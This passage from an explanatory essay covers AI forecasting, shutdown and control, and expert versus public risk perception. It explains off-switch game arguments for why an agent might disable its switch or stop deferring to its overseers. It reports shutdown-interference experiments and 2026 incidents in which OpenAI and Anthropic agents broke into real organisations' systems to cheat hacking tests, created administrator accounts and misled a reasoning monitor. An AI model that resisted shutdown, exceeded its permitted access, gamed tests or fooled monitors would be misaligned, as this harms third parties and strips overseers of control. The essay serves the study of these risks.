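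Predictions about jobs have gone wrong in a similar way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs in one to five years, so his prediction can't be proven wrong before 2030.

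OpenAI had more success with a prediction about its own research. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI both chose the definition and judged whether it had been met. Two months later it reported a 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours, which suggests that the intern still needs a lot of supervision.

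A forecaster can also err in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited in August 2025 an argument for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. If it had been right, the time horizon might have reached eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was only a little over two. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was much higher.

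These examples are too few to show which group predicts better, and people remember bold predictions that failed more easily than dull ones that came true. But they suggest that outsiders tend to underestimate what models will be able to do, while insiders tend to underestimate how long a new ability will take to change how people work. Seeing an unreleased model early helps lab staff predict what models will be able to do. It helps much less with predicting how soon work will change, because that depends on hospitals, offices and customers that lab staff know no better than anyone else.

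### How closeness can mislead

People who work with AI every day can misjudge even its effect on their own work. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Writing a prompt and waiting for an answer may feel easier than writing code, even when checking and correcting the answer takes up the time saved.

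METR also asked economists and machine learning researchers, who had not done the work, to predict the result. The economists expected time savings of 39 percent, and the machine learning researchers expected 38 percent. Both groups were further off than the programmers, who were themselves wrong about whether AI had helped.

METR's trial is a reason to be careful with what lab staff report about their own productivity. OpenAI's researchers may be right that agents are speeding up their work, but the programmers in the trial had the same impression. Counting lines of code or experiments is only a partial check, because a researcher can produce more of both without learning faster. The published part of METR's case about Anthropic is less affected by this problem, because it centres on how quickly the models' test scores improved. Outsiders can't tell whether the same is true of the evidence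 Anthropic removed, which METR had found more informative.

METR's original result is also dated. The programmers used tools from early 2025 and knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. In a larger follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, but neither result ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers who did not want to work without AI had refused to take part or had held back tasks.

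In a November 2026 pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used AI, the pilot didn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without it.

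## Can an AI system be switched off?

People who agree on how fast AI is improving can still disagree about whether anyone could stop it. About a third of the AI experts in Field's survey agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, but that could mean anything from ending a conversation, which is easy, to halting development worldwide, which may be close to impossible. In the cases companies have disclosed so far, the main obstacle has usually been customers' objections, staff not realising what their agents were doing, or a company's expectation that its rivals would carry on, and rarely the AI system itself.

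### Ending a conversation

Closing a chat window reliably ends a conversation because the model computes a reply only when the surrounding software sends it text. Without new text, the model cannot produce any output, including an objection.

After a user closes a chat window, the company may keep a record of the conversation, and many chatbots save notes about the user for later conversations. Some products also continue working on a long task, such as compiling a research report. In that case, the user has started an agent and must cancel the task to stop it.

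The everyday belief that people can switch AI off is therefore correct for the chatbots most people know. It is a poor guide to the other three cases, because no single user controls any of them.

### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI's attempts to retire GPT-4o show that a company can withdraw a model quickly, but that its customers can make this difficult. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the model, while others had come to treat it as a friend and described the change as a loss. Sam Altman promised the next day that paying subscribers could have it back, and OpenAI restored it within days.

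In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which, given ChatGPT's size, was probably hundreds of thousands of people. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to their relatives' suicides. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

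GPT-4o had no means of preventing its removal. Pressure from its users kept it available for six more months. A company might face much stronger pressure to keep running a model that hospitals or banks relied on, since withdrawing it could do harm.

The withdrawal was also partial, because OpenAI left GPT-4o available to developers, who could still build it into their products. A company can also withdraw a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it had released to the public. Keeping them lets researchers study old models and the company reverse a mistaken withdrawal, but a stored model can also be run again, and someone could steal it.

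The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it once it has been released. The weights are an ordinary computer file, and a downloaded copy runs without contacting the maker. The maker can take down its own copy and forbid further use in the licence, but it has no list of everyone who has the file and no way to disable their copies. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove the file, but copies kept circulating.

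The largest open-weight models need expensive chips, so a government could put pressure on the data centres that run them. This would work poorly for smaller models, which run on a good home computer.

Some people choose open-weight models because nobody can take them away. After the attack on its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial providers' frontier models to analyse the attacker's activity. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters did not distinguish defenders from attackers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. If a provider had been able to withdraw the model, it might have prevented someone from using it for a crime, but it could also have left Hugging Face without help in an emergency.

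### Why a system might resist

A stored model cannot act, but an agent in the middle of a task can, and some of its actions might make it harder to stop.

Suppose an agent chooses whichever action gives it the highest expected score. It gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if it fails, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 8. If it can disable the switch for a 1-point penalty, its expected score is 9. It will therefore disable the switch, although it has no fear of death and nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Stuart Russell makes the same argument about a robot sent for coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

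According to the argument from instrumental convergence, the same calculation applies to almost any task. The argument assumes that the system plans ahead, takes account of the switch and has some way to interfere with it, and that nothing in its training or design discourages it from doing so.

An obvious remedy is to penalize the system for touching the switch. The designer would then have to anticipate every other way the system could avoid shutdown, such as misleading the operator or starting a copy elsewhere. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University, proposed making the system indifferent instead, by giving it as much reward for being switched off as it would have earned by carrying on. It would then gain nothing by resisting, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working or report a fault in it. If the reward for shutdown were slightly too high, the system might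 try to provoke people into switching it off.

In experiments by Palisade Research and others since 2025, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a drive to keep operating or only that the models prioritized their task over a conflicting instruction.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a machine should try to do what a person wants while remaining unsure what that is. The person's decision to switch it off then gives the machine useful information about what they want.

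The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can take an action without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is the value of the outcome to the human.

Imagine an agent that is about to delete some old files to free up space. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this will help its owner, which would be worth +10, and a 40 percent chance that the owner needs the files, which would be worth −10. Its three options have these values:

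- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for an owner who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner allows the deletion only when it helps.

The owner has information that the agent lacks, so the agent gets the best result by waiting. It leaves the off switch alone for that reason.

Suppose the owner sometimes makes mistakes, choosing wrongly with probability e whether the deletion would help or harm. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. Acting is worth 2, so waiting is better only while e is below 0.4. Waiting is worth 5 if the owner is wrong one time in ten, but only 1 if he decides by tossing a coin, in which case the agent would do better to ignore him.

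The agent's confidence matters as much as the owner's reliability. If p is the chance that the action is good, acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (p − e). When p is above one half, waiting is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the owner is less likely to make a mistake than the action is to be bad.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a flawless owner | Owner's error rate above which the agent stops waiting |
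|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain its action is good has no reason to wait for its owner's decision, since it gains nothing by waiting and loses something if the owner makes a mistake. This would be harmless if the agent always knew what people wanted, but people need an off switch because a machine can be certain and wrong.

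The original paper's results covered only particular patterns of belief and human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended them to any pattern and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Uncertainty is still necessary in this more general case.

The main objection to the approach is the problem of fully updated deference. A system that learns from people's choices becomes more confident about what they want, so it moves down the table. Once it expects to learn nothing more from them, it stops deferring. This does little harm if the system has learned the right thing. But if its designers left people's true wishes out of the possibilities it considers, more evidence will only make it more confident in a wrong answer. Ryan Carey's 2018 paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which a designer's error of this kind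 removes the system's reason to obey a shutdown command.

A defender of the approach can reply that a well-designed system would allow for mistakes in its own design and never become certain. That is a sensible aim, but the designers would have to get that right too. Carey argued for systems that would obey a shutdown command even if only one small, verified component worked correctly.

The machine also often has information that people lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human who reasons perfectly but sees only part of the situation. Such a human might stop a strange-looking bank transfer when the machine has information showing that it will prevent a loss. Even a machine with exactly the same goals as the human will therefore sometimes achieve them better by avoiding shutdown. In some versions of the game, allowing limited communication made the machine defer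 to the human less often, although it improved the outcome for both.

Companies do not build today's frontier models as players in this game, and nobody has shown that training makes them suitably uncertain about what people want. The game is more useful for explaining why overconfidence is dangerous, and the incidents of 2026 include an example.

### Halting an agent: OpenAI and Hugging Face

Ending an agent's program is usually easy, but its operators first have to know what the agent is doing and decide that its behavior is serious enough to stop. OpenAI failed to do either before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

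OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several warnings. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents taking a test of their hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

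The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know how significant the communication between agents was.

Agents reached the internet again the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

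Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, which had spread through several groups of its computers over a weekend. Staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. They also changed their alarms so that serious alerts would reach someone within minutes on any day. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible.

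On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later its own monitoring raised another alarm. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and told the public the following day.

Stopping the test runs was quicker than the rest of the cleanup, in which responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. The cleanup mattered because the changes an agent makes can remain after it stops running. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model had regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind.

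It took longer still to shut down the model that had driven most of the attack. By 23 July, staff reported that they had ended all work involving its family of models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that was still running with little traffic. OpenAI owned every copy but needed more than one attempt to find them all. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

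These events resemble Norbert Wiener's bottle factory more than a machine that resists being switched off. The operators could have switched the agents off on 27 June, but they did not realise they should. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thought "rogue" was the wrong word for agents that had cheated at the job they were given. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

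Woodward's point is reassuring about the agents' motives but less so about control, because agents that don't want freedom can still do damage for several days before anyone stops them. Under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the incident was not a loss of control, because OpenAI had a way to regain control and did. A more capable group of agents would also have had those several days to act.

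OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. This is good news for ChatGPT users, but companies will still have to test dangerous abilities without all the usual safeguards.

### Halting an agent: Anthropic's four incidents

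OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found signs that this had happened in some of them, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest case known at the time dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

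The models were taking a test in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September. The case dated from January, but the first search had missed it. Anthropic came across it in August while gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

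| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems | It had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target | No, although its written reasoning identified the company as real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | No, and it kept describing the internet as simulated |
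| Unreleased research model | Broke into a company's application after failing to reach its intended target | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had plenty of time to step in, but nobody was watching. The online store automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but by then the model had already used credentials from one of the 15 systems to enter a security company's network.

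The Opus 4.6 case is unusual in the debate over whether AI will let people turn it off, because the agent needed a way to stop and did not have one. An operator can fix that fairly easily by giving agents a clear way to abandon a task and report why.

Ideally, agents would also reliably stop when they should. In July Anthropic took some comfort that the research model, the newest of the three it had disclosed by then, had ended its attack without being told to. Its later assessment was less hopeful. When researchers restarted the model from various points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

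Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents, which it had first called closer to operational failures than to alignment failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions when researchers edited the record to make the real internet easier to recognise, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence.

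A model that concludes that nothing it does is real has no reason to check with anyone, much like the certain agent in the off-switch game. Opus 4.7 behaved more like the uncertain agent in one respect, attacking much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Newer models did better, but their restraint is still unreliable. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models always described the setting as simulated, correctly in this case, before taking harmful actions.

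An automatic off switch needs something to trigger it, such as a monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another new type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A trigger that relies on the agent's own account can therefore fail when the agent is most mistaken.

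Anthropic stresses that the models stuck to the exercises they were given, did not work together and did not try to hide what they had done. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

### The kill switch bill

On 23 July, within days of the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

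The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). One trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. This definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it would probably have covered the July attack.

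It is less clear that the bill would have ended the attack sooner. OpenAI could already shut its agents down, and did so once it understood what they had done. Homeland Security could not have ordered a shutdown until someone told it that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI itself worked that out only on 20 July. The power to order a shutdown would matter more if a company knew about a danger and refused to act, perhaps for fear of losing customers. Requiring companies to monitor agents and report incidents quickly would do more against a similar attack.

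A developer of an open-weight model could not fully comply with a strict shutdown law, since it cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Such a law might therefore discourage companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models. Some people would welcome this, but Hugging Face's experience during the attack is an argument against it.

### Halting development

A company can stop training a model at any time, as OpenAI did with its research model on 25 July, but no person or government can make every developer stop. Although many Americans would accept a pause, an American law would not bind developers in China.

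In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements rather than a complete halt to development. It would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators inside access. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This power would be closer to an off switch for development than the House bill, though it would apply to one model at a time.

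Amodei suggests limiting recursive self-improvement with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in pretraining Anthropic's next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explained that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

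Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and refine existing models during the delay, and the new model benefits from some of that work.

The waiting periods did better. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are generous because they are based on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to an AI model. They are also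 medians of very wide ranges, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

Six weeks spent protecting the model's weights could be very valuable even if the two-to-three-day estimate is right and the technology arrived at almost the same time, because a company cannot recall weights once they are stolen, just as it cannot recall published ones. But the delay was a small test of whether a company will halt development voluntarily, and Anthropic remained free to end it.

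Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. A national law could create such penalties for AI companies and remove each American company's fear that its domestic rivals would continue if it stopped.

An American pause would not remove the fear of China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped for a year and Chinese developers continued at the same speed, that lead could disappear. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so a pause might slow them too, but nobody knows by how much. This is why Lifland would use a pause to seek an agreement with China.

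Amodei also wants talks, and continued controls on exports of advanced chips. He welcomed White House steps towards a hotline through which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could help contain an agent that had crossed a border, but it would not limit what either country trains.

An agreement to halt development would have to cover something each side could check. Frontier training currently needs so many chips and so much electricity that it is easier to detect than most software work. Lifland favours capping the computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that reach a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety. His approach would let safer projects continue, but two rival governments would have to agree on what counts as safe, and the companies' own researchers disagree about that. A cap on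 computing would be easier to verify, but it would hold back both safe and dangerous research. Governments would also have to lower it as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

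## Why the groups judge the risk differently

People who know about the same incidents and test results judge the danger very differently. Surveys show that the public expects slower progress in AI than experts do, yet likes AI less, and that some of the people who build AI are both deeply impressed by it and deeply afraid of it. Psychologists, sociologists and forecasters have suggested explanations, most of which can be tested with surveys or experiments.

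### Underestimating fast growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. People tend to expect it to rise by the same amount each period, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias.

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had risen from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 20,000. In tasks like this, two thirds of people often gave answers below a tenth of the correct figure. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor daily experience of things that grow this way improved their answers.

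*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that at METR's original doubling time of about seven months, the length of the tasks AI can do more than triples each year. At that rate, if the best model can do one-hour tasks now, the best model a year ago could do tasks of about 18 minutes. Someone who expected the same 42-minute gain every year would soon greatly underestimate what AI can do.

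| Years from now | Expecting the same gain each year | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 3 | 3.1 hours | 35 hours |
| 5 | 4.5 hours | 380 hours |

If this bias shapes opinion, the public should expect slower progress than people who follow the trend. It does in LEAP, where the public's median forecast for eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts'.

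But experts can also underestimate AI progress. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional superforecasters to predict AI scores on two difficult tests, one of competition mathematics and one of knowledge across many subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that their predictions were too low, as they were again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts predicted even lower scores.

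People who expect a slowdown may also have better reasons than a miscalculation. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed. METR's much higher estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 counts against that finding, but one uncertain estimate does not settle the paper's main argument, that exponential forecasts are fragile.

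The bias explains fear less well. If people are calm because they think powerful AI is far away, telling them it is close should alarm them. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group was given no date. The dates had little effect on when people expected jobs to disappear or which policies they supported. Only the 2060 forecast clearly increased worry about losing work, perhaps because readers found it more believable. People might still worry more if they believed such AI would arrive within two years, but reading a forecast was not enough to convince them.

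In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and colleagues list exponential growth bias among the reasons warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. Of the themes they tested on 1,063 people, extinction did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. The result is consistent with exponential growth bias, but also with a simpler explanation they mention, that people avoid thinking about their own deaths.

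### Weighing risks against benefits

People often judge how dangerous a technology is by how they feel about it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. The more they like it, the larger its benefits and the smaller its risks seem to them. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that reading about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power could lower people's estimates of its risks, even though they had learned nothing new about the risks.

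AI experts chose to work on AI and presumably like it, so the heuristic predicts they will see less danger in it than the public does. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. They rated each statement for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. The study appeared in a journal as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

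Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reported its best-known result, that benefits drove the experts' judgements about three times as strongly as risks did. The figure comes from fitting a formula to each group's answers, with every rating on a scale from −1 to +1:

Experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

Public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

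The experts seem to have been more positive than the public mainly because they saw less risk and more benefit in the study's statements about AI, rather than because they weighed the two differently. On average, the experts rated risk at 0.19 and benefit at 0.15, while the public rated them at 0.35 and −0.05. Benefits counted 3.2 times as much as risks for the experts and 1.95 times as much for the public, but this difference appears to explain little of the gap in overall value. Combining the public's average ratings with either group's formula gives a value of −0.20, compared with the experts' average of −0.04.

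People who rated AI as riskier also tended to rate it as less useful, which is some evidence of the heuristic. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Knowing more about AI may help people judge risk and benefit separately, but people could also connect the two for sensible reasons. Someone who expects AI to make frequent medical errors, for example, has reason to rate it as both riskier and less useful.

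The study is a limited guide to the present because Brauner and colleagues collected the data in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. Half of the experts had also worked on AI for five years or less. Compared with the public, the experts as a group thought AI was less likely to escape human control, so the study does little to explain why some lab staff are alarmed. The heuristic also cannot explain the views of Dario Amodei, who expects both enormous benefits and serious danger.

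### Whether knowing more raises concern

Scientists who meet public resistance often assume that people would worry less if they understood more, while some people who warn about AI assume that anyone who understood it would be worried. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute gives some support to both assumptions, depending on how one measures knowledge.

The survey's respondents were asked which tasks on a list AI could already do, and were sorted into three groups by how many of their 16 answers were correct. They were then asked whether certain benefits were good reasons to develop "Expert-level AI", meaning systems that match skilled people at a wide range of tasks, and whether certain risks were good reasons not to develop "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that would far exceed skilled people.

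| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop Expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |

People who did well on the test were more worried about AI, but they also saw more value in its benefits. This again doesn't fit the idea that people either like a technology or fear it.

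Unlike people who scored high on the test, those who claimed to know a lot about AI were more likely to support developing it without restrictions. Forty-six percent of people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert supported this, as did 52 percent of those who worked in AI and 39 percent of both daily users and people with low test scores. High scorers used AI about as much as everyone else, so frequent use had little to do with knowing what AI can do.

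The result is partly due to the test's design. Two of the answers counted as correct were that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who have read about experiments showing this will score higher, and they will also have read something alarming. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older and more than half had degrees, so age and education may explain some of the difference. People who clicked through the survey without reading it would also tend to score low and give moderate answers to every question.

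Experiments can show more directly whether information changes minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the danger of superintelligence, discussed objections raised by the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

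People new to the subject changed their risk estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Before the talk, attendees who knew a great deal about the arguments were no more worried than those who knew little.

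Arguments sway a less committed audience less. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly* summarises an experiment on about 570 people, in which reading an argument for AI risk raised the estimated chance of catastrophe by an average of 1.3 percent. When the researchers added counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The results also depended on whether people answered with a slider, buttons or a text box. Field's short readings had hardly changed AI experts' views either.

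All these experiments used words, and hands-on experience may work differently. It seems to change what people worry about more than whether they worry. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed employees of a US state transport department who tried Microsoft's Copilot. After the pilot, fewer of them worried about accuracy and privacy. But concern about its effect on the workforce rose from 20 to 43 percent among staff whose view of Copilot had held steady or improved, and from 5 to 48 percent among those whose view had worsened. News about AI and jobs during the pilot might explain part of the increase. Copilot is also an office assistant, so the result can't show how people would react to watching a frontier agent work for a day.

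### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, found in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, that the people most confident in a missile's accuracy figures were officials and officers who used the figures without producing them. The engineers who produced the figures knew how much judgement had gone into them and were less confident. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme, or who favoured a rival weapon such as the bomber, doubted the figures most.

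MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, called it an oversimplification to expect those closest to a technology to trust it most. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people closest to the technology, lower among those a step further away, and highest among distant opponents. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the certainty trough.

If the trough applies to AI, lab staff will have doubts about control, people who use or study the models without building them will be the most confident, and the public will have the greatest doubts. Pew's finding that experts are hopeful and the public is wary fits this pattern well. So does Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is the kind of gap an insider would know about. But he is one person, and without a representative survey of lab staff, nobody can tell how common such doubts are among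 them.

The trough also concerns only one kind of confidence, that a technology works as its makers claim, whereas people can have separate views on how powerful AI will become and whether anyone can control it. Confidence that AI will become powerful seems mostly to fall with distance from the labs, whose staff expect enormous power while the public expects slow progress. There might be a trough only in confidence that AI can be controlled. Unlike MacKenzie's engineer, who worried that the missile might not work, an alarmed researcher at Anthropic worries that the model will work too well.

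Evidence on users is mixed as well. UC Irvine (2025) reported experiments in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers, and daily users in the Rutgers survey overrated their own understanding of AI. Both results fit the confident middle of MacKenzie's curve. But trust has fallen as more people have taken up AI. According to R&D World, a 2025 study of 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In the countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, people had become less trusting and more worried. Users may trust individual answers, such as one about a recipe, but distrust the technology as a whole.

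The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, raised a more basic objection. She found it hard to separate the producers of climate models from the users, because many scientists were both and several groups built different parts. The same is true of AI companies, whose staff use today's model to write the code for the next one. Lahsen also found that modellers were sometimes worse than other scientists at spotting the flaws in their own models. Similarly, in July 2026 Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

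### The comparison with nuclear power

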